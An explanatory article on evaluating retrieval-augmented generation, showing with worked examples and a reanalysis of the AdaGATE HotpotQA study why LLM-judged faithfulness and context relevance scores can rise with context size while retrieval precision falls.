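# Why judged grounding scores can rise with context size while retrieval precision falls, and how to evaluate retrieval-augmented generation accordingly

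## What retrieval-augmented generation is and how its scores are computed

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using a language model and a collection of documents. A search program finds passages in the collection that resemble the question, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its prompt. RAG compensates for two weaknesses that *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) describes in models that work from memory alone: they cannot answer questions about events after their training, and they retain rarely mentioned facts poorly. Common uses include customer support, fact-checking and search in legal or medical texts.

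Developers often use a second language model to grade these systems, partly by checking whether the passages support the answer. That score can rise when the system supplies more passages, even though a smaller share of them is relevant to the question. The reason depends on what each score counts and what that count is measured against.

### From question to grade

*Faithfulness*, a documentation page for Es and colleagues' grading toolkit Ragas, uses the example question "Where and when was Einstein born?" A retrieval-augmented system could answer it from an encyclopedia. Before any question arrives, a program cuts the articles into passages, called chunks, and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current pipeline of this kind, written for the statistical language R.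 In its tests, a chunk held up to 1,600 characters and shared 480 of them with its neighbour, which lowers the risk of splitting a fact between chunks.

When a question comes in, the program embeds it too, ranks the chunks by their similarity to it, and takes the top k as the context. Rehman and colleagues set k to 5. The program puts the context and the question into a prompt, a language model writes the answer, and a log records the question, the chunks and the answer for later grading.

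The search does not determine k, so in practice a developer picks one value for all questions. With k set to five, a question that needs one passage still gets five. Rehman and colleagues point out that a similarity search returns its k closest matches even if none is relevant to the question, so five passages about Einstein's violin could go into the prompt for a question about his birth. Their package can drop chunks below a chosen similarity, but the typical call they print sets that cutoff to zero.

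### Precision and recall

To measure the search on its own, human annotators mark the passages in the collection that are needed to answer each question, called gold passages. Retrieval recall is the share of gold passages that the search found, and retrieval precision is the share of retrieved passages that are gold. *The Relationship between Recall and Precision* (Buckland and Gey, 1994) describes recall as the completeness of a search and precision as its purity.

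Suppose the encyclopedia has two gold passages for the Einstein question. The first gives his date and country of birth, the second gives the town, and the search ranks them first and fourth. The last column of the table shows a related measure, explained below.

| k | Gold passages found | Recall | Precision | Rank-weighted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
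| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Recall cannot fall as k grows, because its denominator is fixed at the two gold passages and a longer list from the same ranking keeps everything in the shorter one. Precision has k as its denominator, so every extra passage that is not gold lowers it. Precision can recover briefly, as it does here between k = 3 and k = 4, but a batch of new passages raises it only if the gold share within the batch is higher than the precision so far. Search engines make this harder by design, because they put the passages they rate most relevant first. Buckland and Gey show that the trade-off between recall and precision is unavoidable for any search that does consistently better than random selection. One real query they plotted, from a standard test collection, had a similar brief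 recovery on an otherwise falling curve.

Precision and recall are also related by the identity precision = recall × N / k, where N is the number of gold passages. Once recall reaches 1, precision equals N / k and falls as k grows, however good the search is. For a question with two gold passages, precision cannot exceed 0.4 at k = 5 or 0.2 at k = 10. Low precision at a large k is therefore partly due to the question having few gold passages, and may not indicate a fault in the search engine. A second search within the results of the first can improve both measures, as Buckland and Gey note, though some trade-off remains.

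The Ragas toolkit's *Context Precision* is easily confused with retrieval precision because of its name. It averages the precision at each rank that holds a relevant passage. In the documentation's example, a passage on the Eiffel Tower followed by one on the Brandenburg Gate scores 1.0 for a question about the Eiffel Tower, and the same two passages in reverse order score 0.5. Passages ranked after the last relevant one have no effect, so, as Rehman and colleagues observe, the score does not measure how much irrelevant material the context contains. In the last column of the table, this rank-weighted score stays the same between k = 4 and k = 10, while precision drops from 0.50 to 0.20. Ragas also offers a version that compares passage identifiers with a gold list, and only this version is retrieval precision in the ordinary sense. If two of four retrieved passages are on the list, it gives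 0.5.

### Why a model does the grading

Gold labels take human work, and grading the answers takes more. *ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) describes the traditional routine, in which developers collect hand annotations for test questions, passages and responses specific to their field. In the study by Rehman and colleagues, each annotator gave 1,053 verdicts for 90 questions: 450 on passages, 130 on statements in the reference answers, 383 on claims in the generated answers and 90 on whole answers. Gold labels on passages stay valid when k changes, but verdicts on claims do not, because a new k brings a new context and usually a new answer.

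*Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ispas, Simon and colleagues, 2025) reviews the cheaper automatic scores that existed before language models could grade answers. Exact matching is fast but fails when the wording changes, and scores based on shared words cannot detect when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Both also need a reference answer, and Es and colleagues note that people who build RAG systems usually do not have one. A language model judge does not need identical wording, and for some measures it does not need a reference answer. It can also grade every setting that a developer wants to try.

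Rehman and colleagues had two people and a judge model decide whether the supplied context alone supported each claim, regardless of whether the claim was true in general. The judge and the humans agreed on 90% to 93% of the claims, but nearly all the claims were supported, so a judge that always answered yes would have scored close to that. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was 0.26, −0.01 and 0.30 between the judge and the humans on the three document collections, compared with 0.60, 0.62 and 0.75 between the two humans. Rehman and colleagues put more weight on a coefficient that is less sensitive to lopsided labels, and by that measure they call the agreement very strong. But a faithfulness check is meant to catch the rare unsupported claims, and the judge and the humans seldom agreed on which claims those were. The judge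 was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so a stronger one may do better. The context always held five passages, so the results do not show how agreement changes with k.

### The faithfulness score

Faithfulness, which many tools call groundedness, is the degree to which the context supports the answer. The usual way to compute it comes from Es and colleagues and has three steps.

1. The judge receives the question and the answer and turns each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements, or claims. The set of claims is S. The context plays no part in this step.
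2. The judge receives the context and the list of claims. For each claim it writes a brief explanation and then a verdict, yes or no, on whether the context supports it. The claims with a yes form the set V.
3. A program divides the one count by the other: F = |V| / |S|.

Ispas and colleagues use the example of an answer that says Einstein was born in Barcelona, Spain, in 1879. Their first step splits it into three claims: born in Spain, born in Barcelona, and born in 1879. Suppose the context is a single passage from the Ragas documentation, which gives the birth date as 14 March 1879 and describes Einstein as a German-born physicist. The passage supports the year but not the city or country, so F = 1/3. The answer's one mistake, about the place, counts as two unsupported claims because the judge listed city and country separately. If the judge had listed "born in Barcelona, Spain" as one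 claim, the same answer would have scored 1/2. The score therefore depends somewhat on how finely the judge divides the answer into claims.

The correct answer "Einstein was born in Ulm, Germany, on 14 March 1879" also contains three claims. At k = 1 the context is again the single passage with the date and the country. Two claims pass (Ragas counts "German-born" as support for "born in Germany"), the claim about Ulm fails, and F = 2/3. At k = 4 the context also includes the second gold passage, which names the town, so F rises to 1 even though the answer is unchanged. Over the same step, retrieval precision falls from 1.00 to 0.50.

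Faithfulness is measured against the context the system supplied, so the standard changes when k changes. In this example the rise is justified because the larger context contained new evidence, but the formula does not require new evidence for the score to rise. V grows whenever the judge finds support anywhere in the context, and unused passages do not enter the calculation. The formula also does not measure whether an answer is true, so an answer that repeats an error from the context gets full marks, and a true answer loses marks if the context lacks support for it.

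If the answer and its list of claims are fixed, only |V| can change with k. In a running system, the model that writes the answer also receives the larger context and may write a longer or more cautious answer, which changes |S|. Comparing average F at two values of k mixes these effects.

Es and colleagues tested their score on 50 Wikipedia pages about events from 2022 onwards. For each page, ChatGPT answered a question twice, once with the page's introduction in the prompt and once without, and two annotators picked the more faithful answer. The Ragas score agreed with the annotators in 95% of the pairs. Agreement was 72% when ChatGPT instead marked each answer from 0 to 10, and 54%, close to chance, when it chose between the two answers. Splitting the answer into claims evidently helps. But the contrast was easy because one answer in each pair was written without a source, and the annotators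 judged both answers against the same page. The test supports using F to rank answers within one context. Es and colleagues did not test whether a score of 0.8 at k = 2 means the same as 0.8 at k = 10.

The current Ragas documentation keeps the formula and states it in terms of the retrieved context. In its worked example, an answer with the right country but the wrong day scores 0.5. Ragas now also lets users replace the general language model in the second step with a small trained classifier, Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open, without changing the standard for the verdicts. The measure has spread beyond Ragas. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it with the same formula, and Databricks offers it as a ready-made scorer.

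### Answer relevance

Answer relevance measures whether an answer addresses the question, which even a perfectly faithful answer can fail to do. In the method of Es and colleagues, the judge reads the answer and writes several questions that it could be an answer to, three by default according to Ragas' *Response Relevancy*. A program then embeds these questions and the original one, measures the similarity of each to the original as the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and averages the results. "Einstein was born in Barcelona in 1879" should score well because the measure ignores factual accuracy. It also ignores the context, so changing k can affect it only by changing the answer.

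### The ARES judges

Ragas relies on fixed prompts to a general-purpose model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues considered this too rigid, so they built ARES, which trains small judge models on the user's own documents.

The training data are synthetic. A language model, FLAN-T5 XXL, reads a passage from the collection and writes a question and answer about it. ARES keeps the question only if a search for it ranks the original passage first. The resulting triples of question, passage and answer are the positive examples. Half of the negative examples are easy and half are hard. To make an easy one, ARES pairs the question with a random unrelated passage or with an answer that belongs to another passage. To make a hard one, it pairs the question with another passage from the same document or has FLAN-T5 write an answer that contradicts the source. Hard negatives matter because they resemble real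 search errors. For example, a search for Einstein's birthplace might return a passage about his school years, which is related but doesn't say where he was born.

ARES then trains three copies of DeBERTa-v3-Large, a model with 304 million parameters, to classify such triples. One copy judges context relevance, one answer faithfulness and one answer relevance, each with a yes or no verdict. A system's score is the share of yes verdicts over a sample of its outputs, after a statistical correction based on about 150 or more human-labelled examples. Saad-Falcon and colleagues needed 1,350 labels to rank nine simulated systems by direct human grading, at 150 labels per system. ARES used 300 labels and ranked the systems more accurately on average.

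ARES gives one verdict on the whole answer, so its faithfulness score can be very different from that of Ragas. Ragas gives the Ulm answer at k = 1 a score of 0.67 because two of its three claims are supported. A correct ARES judge would label the same answer unfaithful because it goes beyond the passage, and the answer would add nothing to the system's score. ARES's overall scores can also be close to correct when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. On two sets of human-labelled answers, its faithfulness judge was right in 84.0% and 62.5% of cases, yet the overall scores came within 2.5 points of the true ones.

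ARES users no longer have to train a judge. An example configuration in Socket's *ARES*, a copy of the package's instructions, uses an off-the-shelf Llama model as the judge and guides it with a few worked examples.

The ARES judges' questions refer to a single passage, which limits what ARES can measure as k grows. For context relevance the question is "Is the passage returned relevant for answering the given query?", and for faithfulness it is whether the answer stays within "the retrieved passage". The experiments also used single passages. Every synthetic question came from one passage, and each of the existing RAG systems that Saad-Falcon and colleagues ranked retrieved exactly one. The questions are clear at k = 1, but at k = 4 a user has to decide whether to show the judge the passages one at a time or joined into a single text, and that choice can determine the result. For example,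 the Ulm answer takes its date from one passage and its town from another, so it is faithful to the joined text but not to either passage alone.

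## The HotpotQA comparison in which the least precise system scored highest

Guo, Wang and Wang found in *AdaGATE* (2026) that ARES-style scores can favour a system whose context is mostly irrelevant. They compared seven configurations of retrieval-augmented systems on the same 200 questions. The configuration with the lowest retrieval precision, 0.278, scored highest for context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance, and the two with the highest precision scored lowest. Guo and colleagues concluded that the scores reflect "context availability rather than evidence precision". Their results could also mean that the larger contexts scored well because they more often contained the evidence.

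The study was a course project at New York University, and the judged scores were a side result. It mainly tested AdaGATE, its own method of choosing passages, which achieved the best balance of precision and recall.

### Questions, systems and judges

The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia that were meant to require combining two pages. In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) classified 100 of the questions by hand. Most needed a fact from each page, and 42% needed a chain, in which the reader has to identify a linking person or thing before looking for the answer. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that asks for the former name of the animal that the Lomako Yokokala nature reserve protects. One page identifies the animal as the bonobo, and another gives its former name,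 pygmy chimpanzee. Other questions compare two things, such as the nationalities of the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood.

Each question has two gold pages and eight distractors, pages that share vocabulary with the question. Guo and colleagues put the pages for 1,000 questions into one index of 10,919 passages and ran 200 of the questions against it. They counted a passage as gold if its title matched a gold page's title, and counted each title only once.

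Basic RAG, the simplest system in the comparison, passes on the top three passages. Self-RAG has a model grade the retrieved passages and discard the ones it considers irrelevant, which sometimes leaves none. The other three systems work as follows:

- Adaptive-k, which Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani introduced in *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA* (2025), sorts the candidates by similarity to the question, cuts the list at the largest drop between neighbours, and then adds the next five passages as a safety margin.
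- SEAL-RAG, from Lahmy and Yozevitch's *Replace, Don't Expand* (2025), lists the facts still missing from a context of fixed size, searches for them with short queries, and swaps the least useful passage for a better one.
- AdaGATE searches for missing facts in the same way but lets the number of passages vary, keeping those that score well on a formula that rewards filling a gap and penalises repetition.

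Guo and colleagues ran SEAL-RAG and AdaGATE with a limit of one or three repair rounds (L = 1 or L = 3), which brings the total to seven configurations.

The small model gpt-4o-mini wrote all the answers. The larger gpt-4o measured accuracy by comparing each answer with the gold answer. It also gave the three ARES verdicts. Its input for these was only the question, the answer and the retrieved passages, and did not identify the system that had produced them. Each ARES verdict covers a whole answer, so a faithfulness score of 0.63 means that about 126 of the 200 answers passed. Guo and colleagues report no human check of these verdicts.

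### Results on the clean questions

| System | Passages | Precision | Recall | Context relevance | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-k | 8.6 | 0.278 | 0.820 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 69.0% |
| AdaGATE (L = 1) | 2.9 | 0.555 | 0.740 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 63.0% |
| AdaGATE (L = 3) | 3.0 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 64.5% |
| Basic RAG | 3.0 | 0.559 | 0.665 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 58.5% |
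| Self-RAG | up to 3 | 0.645 | 0.500 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 60.5% |
| SEAL-RAG (L = 3) | 1.0 | 0.808 | 0.420 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 68.5% |
| SEAL-RAG (L = 1) | 1.0 | 0.784 | 0.420 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 62.0% |

Of the 200 questions, Adaptive-k answered 138 correctly and SEAL-RAG (L = 3) answered 137, but the judge rated about 126 of Adaptive-k's answers faithful and only about 46 of SEAL-RAG's. With a sample this size, each percentage has a sampling error of roughly six or seven points either way, so chance could explain most of the accuracy differences in the table but not the 40-point gap in faithfulness.

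Adaptive-k's low precision comes largely from its design. The method keeps at least one passage above the cut and adds five below it as a safety margin, so with two gold pages per question its precision cannot exceed 2/6, or 0.33. Guo and colleagues do not state the margin they used, but their average of 8.6 passages fits a margin of five. Taguchi and colleagues designed the method for much longer inputs. On short factual questions with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), it used up to 99% fewer tokens than supplying the whole text. In the HotpotQA comparison it used the most tokens, about 1,100 per question, compared with 360 for AdaGATE.

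SEAL-RAG's single passage is harder to explain from its published description, in which the context keeps a fixed number of passages. Guo and colleagues traced it to the released code, which instructs the model to "choose the fewest entities needed to answer". With gpt-4o-mini, this usually left one entity and therefore one passage. Lahmy and Yozevitch's own results with the same model and three slots are almost identical: 84% precision, 44% recall and 69% correct on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. When gpt-4o ran the search, however, recall was 68%. Each question has two gold pages, so a single passage can reach at most 50% recall, and gpt-4o must often have kept more than one. SEAL-RAG's reduction to one passage in the comparison therefore depends on the smaller model as well as the code.

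### Redundant and corrupted passages

Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison under two harder conditions. For the redundancy condition, they added paraphrased or partly overlapping versions of the gold passages, which nearly doubled the index to 19,854 passages. For the noise condition, they added passages with scrambled word order, misspellings or missing text, and irrelevant passages from other questions. The redundancy condition is more informative because precision and recall no longer move in opposite directions across most of the systems.

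| System | Condition | Passages | Precision | Recall | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG | Clean | 3.0 | 0.559 | 0.665 | 0.44 | 58.5% |
| Basic RAG | Redundancy | 3.0 | 0.862 | 0.498 | 0.30 | 47.5% |
| AdaGATE (L = 1) | Clean | 2.9 | 0.555 | 0.740 | 0.51 | 63.0% |
| AdaGATE (L = 1) | Redundancy | 1.9 | 0.836 | 0.663 | 0.42 | 59.5% |
| Adaptive-k | Clean | 8.6 | 0.278 | 0.820 | 0.63 | 69.0% |
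| Adaptive-k | Redundancy | 14.1 | 0.109 | 0.735 | 0.68 | 72.5% |

Basic RAG's precision rose by 30 points while its recall, its accuracy and all three judged scores fell. Context relevance fell from 0.50 to 0.36, and answer relevance from 0.44 to 0.30. Duplicates account for this. Because the precision figure counts each title once, a recall of 0.498 and a precision of 0.862 together imply little more than one distinct title per question. In a typical case, the three slots held three versions of the same gold page. Such a context has perfect precision but only half the evidence, so a sound judge should give it a lower faithfulness score.

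Under redundancy, AdaGATE and Basic RAG had nearly equal precision, but AdaGATE scored higher on faithfulness (0.42 against 0.30) even though it passed on less text (220 tokens per question against 300). The amount of context therefore cannot explain AdaGATE's higher score, but recall can, because AdaGATE found 66% of the gold pages and Basic RAG found 50%.

Adaptive-k moved in the opposite direction. Its context grew from 8.6 passages to 14.1 and its recall fell, yet its faithfulness rose from 0.63 to 0.68, its context relevance from 0.67 to 0.75 and its answer relevance from 0.59 to 0.67. These increases would be expected if larger contexts inflate the scores, but the rise in faithfulness amounts to about ten questions, which is within sampling error, and accuracy also rose, by seven questions.

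The paper's text also contradicts its full results table on this point. Guo and colleagues write that Adaptive-k's ARES scores "drop sharply" under redundancy, but all three rise in the table. In the same paragraph they write that SEAL-RAG's recall drops further, but in the table it rises from 0.420 to 0.448 (L = 1) and 0.455 (L = 3). The result that most favours inflation therefore holds only if the table is right and the text is wrong.

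Under noise, AdaGATE (L = 1) kept almost the same precision, recall and number of passages as on the clean questions, but its faithfulness fell from 0.51 to 0.44 and its accuracy from 63.0% to 54.0%. A truncated or scrambled copy presumably keeps its page's title, so counting titles would not detect the damage. The judge processes the text, so its score can reflect the missing evidence. In this condition, the judged score followed accuracy better than the retrieval measures did.

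### Inflation or real coverage

Guo and colleagues attribute Adaptive-k's high scores to the size of its context, since at least one passage is more likely to support the answer when there are eight to fourteen of them. They call this inflation, which needs an argument because retrieval is supposed to find passages that support the answer. A larger context can raise the score by including an irrelevant passage that the judge mistakes for support, or a gold page that a smaller context would have missed. One supporting passage may not be enough for a question that draws on two pages, so much of the benefit of a larger context would come from including both gold pages.

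The clean results cannot separate these two routes. Across the seven rows, faithfulness correlates at +0.93 with recall and −0.95 with precision (1 and −1 are perfect correlations). Recall and precision correlate at −0.91, so any score that rises with one will appear to fall with the other. Faithfulness could therefore be rising through inflation as precision falls, or through coverage as recall rises. The seven rows are also not independent, because four of them come from two systems, each run twice. Accuracy hardly correlates with faithfulness (+0.11), mainly because SEAL-RAG had high accuracy but low faithfulness.

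The redundancy results show somewhat more clearly whether faithfulness tracks recall or precision. Adaptive-k's precision of 0.109 is so far from the rest that it dominates any correlation with precision. Among the other six configurations, faithfulness still has a correlation of +0.88 with recall, but only −0.18 with precision. With only six points, this is weak evidence that faithfulness is more closely related to coverage than to precision.

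A calculation from the recall figures also bears on how much inflation the clean scores require. Each HotpotQA question has two gold pages, so recall on a single question is 0, 0.5 or 1. Let f be the share of questions for which the context held both pages. The remaining questions contribute at most 0.5 each, so

average recall ≤ f + 0.5(1 − f), which gives f ≥ 2 × recall − 1.

For Adaptive-k on the clean questions, f is at least 2 × 0.820 − 1 = 0.64, meaning at least 64% of its contexts contained both gold pages. The judge called 63% of its answers faithful, which is no higher than the share of contexts with complete evidence. Under redundancy, f lies between 0.47 and 0.735, and the faithfulness score of 0.68 falls within that range.

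The averages don't show which answers the judge approved. It may have passed some answers that lacked real support and failed a similar number that had it, which would leave the totals unchanged. Finding out would require comparing the verdict on each question with the gold pages in its context. The calculation does show that Adaptive-k's headline score can be explained without assuming that the judge passed any unsupported answers.

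Lahmy and Yozevitch provide independent evidence that the additional passages are useful. They ran Adaptive-k with and without its safety margin on 200 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, another dataset that requires combining pages, with gpt-4o-mini writing the answers. Adding the margin cut precision from 86% to 26% but raised recall from 61% to 77% and the share of correct answers from 40.5% to 60.5%. Most of the added passages were irrelevant, but enough of them contained missing evidence to correct about 40 more answers. Lahmy and Yozevitch did not measure faithfulness in this test, so it is unknown whether faithfulness also rose, or by how much.

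### Why SEAL-RAG scored lowest

Guo and colleagues attribute SEAL-RAG's low faithfulness to refusals. They argue that when its single passage lacks part of the chain, the model declines to answer and the judge marks the refusal as unfaithful. SEAL-RAG did refuse some questions. For example, on a question about a series of science fantasy books for young adults, its search for the missing fact returned nothing new, and it answered "I don't know" instead of *Animorphs*.

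The study's own figures show that refusals can explain only some of the unfaithful ratings. SEAL-RAG (L = 3) answered 68.5% of the questions correctly. Every question has a gold answer, so a refusal cannot count as correct, and refusals make up at most 31.5% of its answers. The judge rated 77% of its answers unfaithful. Even if every wrong answer was a refusal and the judge failed all of them, 45.5% of its answers (77 − 31.5), or about 91 of 200, were correct but rated unsupported. The same calculation gives at least 40% for SEAL-RAG (L = 1) and at least 6% for Adaptive-k.

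Guo and colleagues also support their account by citing a gap between SEAL-RAG's context relevance and its faithfulness, reasoning that refusals lower only faithfulness. They call the gap substantial, but it is 0.02 at L = 1 and 0.03 at L = 3, or about four to six questions. The gap is larger for Basic RAG (0.06) and AdaGATE at L = 1 (0.07). Whether a judge gives a refusal a failing score also depends on the wording of its prompt.

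A better explanation is that one passage often cannot support an answer that depends on two. In the paper's example, the question about Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood, SEAL-RAG (L = 1) retrieved three passages and confirmed both men's nationalities, then reduced the context to one passage and dropped the one on Wood. The model correctly answered "Yes, both American", but the remaining passage could not establish Wood's nationality, so a judge would have been right to rate the answer unsupported.

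Lahmy and Yozevitch present this as a strength. SEAL-RAG works out the first link in a chain while it searches, which frees the context for the page that contains the answer. They call this retrieval-time reasoning and credit it for SEAL-RAG's large lead in accuracy when only one passage is allowed. But the evidence for the first link may no longer be in the context when the judge, or a user checking the answer, looks for it.

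Correct answers of this kind are common on HotpotQA. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 chain questions with one of the two gold paragraphs removed. The students scored 82 out of 100 on word overlap with the gold answers, compared with 87 for a group that saw all the paragraphs. In the bonobo question, for example, only one of the supplied paragraphs was about an animal, so readers could pick out "pygmy chimpanzee" without learning which animal the reserve protects. The bonobo paragraph contains the answer but does not mention the reserve, so a strict judge that saw only this paragraph would rate the correct answer unsupported.

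Min and colleagues also sorted 100 chain questions by what was needed to answer them. One paragraph was enough for 34, whatever the other paragraphs contained. Another 35 could be answered from one paragraph only because the distractors were weak, 27 needed both gold paragraphs, and the remaining 4 had faulty gold answers. If a single passage fully supports the answer to roughly a third of such questions, and SEAL-RAG sometimes kept the wrong passage, a faithfulness score of 0.23 could plausibly be accurate. The comparison is rough because HotpotQA also contains questions that compare two things, and most of those need both pages.

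It is unclear how strictly gpt-4o judged, because Guo and colleagues do not print their prompts. Under the prompt that Saad-Falcon and colleagues wrote for HotpotQA, "Yes, both American" fails without the Ed Wood page, because the answer goes beyond the document. But the results table in *AdaGATE* names a mode of the ARES software, and the sample settings on that mode's documentation page, ARES's *UES/IDP*, appear to contain an error. The faithfulness prompt there repeats the context relevance prompt word for word, so a judge following it would decide whether the document is relevant and never check the answer.

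If Guo and colleagues copied the sample settings, their faithfulness column is a second measurement of context relevance. The two columns do correlate above +0.99 over the clean rows. That could also happen with a correct prompt, because a context sufficient for a short factual answer will normally also support that answer.

AdaGATE had both gold pages in its context and answered the Ed Wood question in the same words as SEAL-RAG. Any difference between the two faithfulness verdicts on this question would therefore have to come from the context or from inconsistency in the judge, but Guo and colleagues do not report the verdicts. In the rest of the study, both the answers and the contexts differed between systems, and no test had the judge grade the same answers against both a small context and a large one.

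## Why context relevance can rise or fall as documents are added

Adaptive-k's context relevance of 0.67 and retrieval precision of 0.278 can both be correct. An ARES-style judge gives the context a single yes or no, without counting the irrelevant passages. Other tools define context relevance as a score that drops with every irrelevant passage. Whether the score rises or falls with k therefore depends on how the tool defines it and how readily the judge accepts passages that only look relevant.

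### Four quantities and one example

Write R(k) for the number of relevant passages among the top k, and N for the number of passages the question needs. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every passage is one sentence long and that the relevant passages are exactly the N needed ones. Four different scores then go by the name of context relevance or context precision:

- Relevant share = R(k) / k. This is the context relevance of the original Ragas paper. The judge copies out the sentences that could help answer the question, and a program divides their number by the number of sentences in the context.
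- Presence = 1 if R(k) is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. A yes or no question about the whole context measures this if one useful passage is enough for a yes.
- Sufficiency = 1 if R(k) = N, and 0 otherwise. The context has to contain everything the answer needs.
- Rank-weighted precision = the average of R(i) / i over every rank i, up to k, that holds a relevant passage, or 0 if there is none. This is the Context Precision of Ragas.

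In this example, two questions each need two passages. The search ranks the relevant passages 1st and 4th for question A, and 4th and 8th for question B. The table gives the average score over the two questions.

| Score | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant share | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Presence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sufficiency | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
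| Rank-weighted precision | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The relevant share starts at 0.50 because A's only passage is relevant and B's is not. At k = 3, each question has two more passages, all irrelevant, so A's share falls to 1/3 and B's stays at 0. The passage at rank 4 is relevant for both questions, so their shares are 2/5 and 1/5 at k = 5. At k = 10, both are 2/10. The share is highest at k = 1, where the context cannot fully answer either question.

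Presence rises once, at rank 4, where B gets its first relevant passage. Sufficiency rises at rank 4, when the evidence for A is complete, and again at rank 8, when the evidence for B is complete. Neither score can fall as k grows, and the same is true of recall.

Rank-weighted precision stays flat partly by coincidence. Between k = 3 and k = 5, A's score falls from 1.00 to 0.75 (the average of 1/1 and 2/4) because its second relevant passage ranks below two irrelevant ones. B's score rises from 0 to 0.25, which cancels the fall. B's second relevant passage is at rank 8, where precision is 2/8, so B's average stays at 0.25.

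A's score stays at 0.75 between k = 5 and k = 10 because A has no relevant passages after rank 4. An irrelevant passage adds no term to the average, so it can lower the score only by reducing the precision at a relevant passage ranked below it.

The formula also ignores relevant passages that the search missed, because it divides by the number of relevant passages found. Average precision, the standard measure in search research, divides by N, the total number of relevant passages. With that divisor, the four averages would be 0.25, 0.25, 0.44 and 0.50, and the score could never fall as k grew.

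At k = 1 the relevant share, presence and rank-weighted precision are all equal. ARES was built for that case, which may be why the difference between a share and a yes or no verdict attracted little attention. The difference shows up in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' comparison of ARES with an early release of Ragas. On simulated systems built from HotpotQA, ARES's context relevance verdicts were 92.3% accurate and Ragas's were 17.2% accurate, yet both tools ranked the systems equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.94. A likely explanation for the accuracy gap is that the human labels were yes or no. A person would label a long passage with one useful sentence as relevant, while Ragas would give it a very low share. Both scores still go up when a system retrieves better passages.

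### What current releases compute

Ragas no longer scores context relevance as the share of the context that is relevant. According to Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics*, the judge rates the whole context 0, 1 or 2 under each of two differently worded prompts, and a program halves and averages the ratings. The stated reasons for the change are lower cost and fewer errors in identifying where sentences begin and end. In the documentation's example, one passage gives Einstein's date of birth and another gives the place, and the context scores 1.0 because the two together fully answer the question.

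By that reasoning, the new score is a graded form of sufficiency. A context with half of the evidence scores 0.5 and one with all of it scores 1.0, so questions A and B would average 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 1.00 as k grows. But the top score is for contexts that are "completely relevant", and a judge could decide that no context with irrelevant passages qualifies. The averages would then be 0.50, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.50. The documentation's example has no irrelevant passages, so it fits both readings.

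Recent results suggest that judges give the top mark easily. *Empirical Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Saad, Borrelli and colleagues, 2026) used Ragas to grade answers to 100 synthetic questions about company sustainability reports. Context relevance was between 0.965 and 0.985, but context recall, the share of the relevant information that the search found, was only 0.58 to 0.61. Under a strict test of sufficiency, many of those contexts should have scored lower.

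Scores under the original formula are on a different scale. *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Academic Literature Navigation in Data Science* (Aytar, Kaya and Kilic, 2024) reports sentence-share scores of 0.302 with a standard embedding model and 0.372 after training the model on 17 textbooks. The researchers kept the context near 850 words for both, because they expected longer contexts to score lower by including more unrelated sentences. Their 0.372 and the 0.97 from the sustainability reports are both called "Ragas context relevance", but readers could learn little about which search was better by comparing them.

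Not all researchers have caught up with the change. In *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) still attribute the sentence-share measure to Ragas and describe its Context Precision as a plain fraction. In their example, the question is by what percentage a company's revenue grew. The top two passages give the revenue for each year, and the third gives the location of the headquarters. They score this context 0.67 on both measures. The rank-weighted formula gives 1.00, because the irrelevant passage comes last.

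DeepEval, another open-source grading toolkit, does compute a share. Its *Contextual Relevancy* score is the number of relevant statements in the context divided by the total. A language model extracts the statements and classifies each as relevant to the question or not. A newer setting replaces the language model with a separate judging model called Jev, which answers three questions: whether every statement is relevant, whether every passage contains something relevant, and how much of the context is relevant. The first answer has twice the weight of each of the others. Suppose a context has five one-statement passages, one of them irrelevant. The default setting gives it 0.80. If Jev answered all three questions correctly and with certainty, the score would be about 0.20, because the irrelevant passage makes the first two answers "no".

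TruLens' *Selecting Spans for Evaluation* describes a judge that rates each passage separately and a program that takes the mean. The default scale runs from 0 to 3, and a passage only slightly connected to the question still earns a 1, so the mean falls more slowly than the strict share of relevant passages. If every irrelevant passage in the two-question example earned a 1, the average would fall from 0.67 of the maximum at k = 1 to 0.47 at k = 10.

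For groundedness, however, TruLens joins all the passages and checks each claim against the whole text. The same extra passages can therefore lower the context relevance score and raise the groundedness score. The scores can diverge this way because TruLens combines passages differently for each, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

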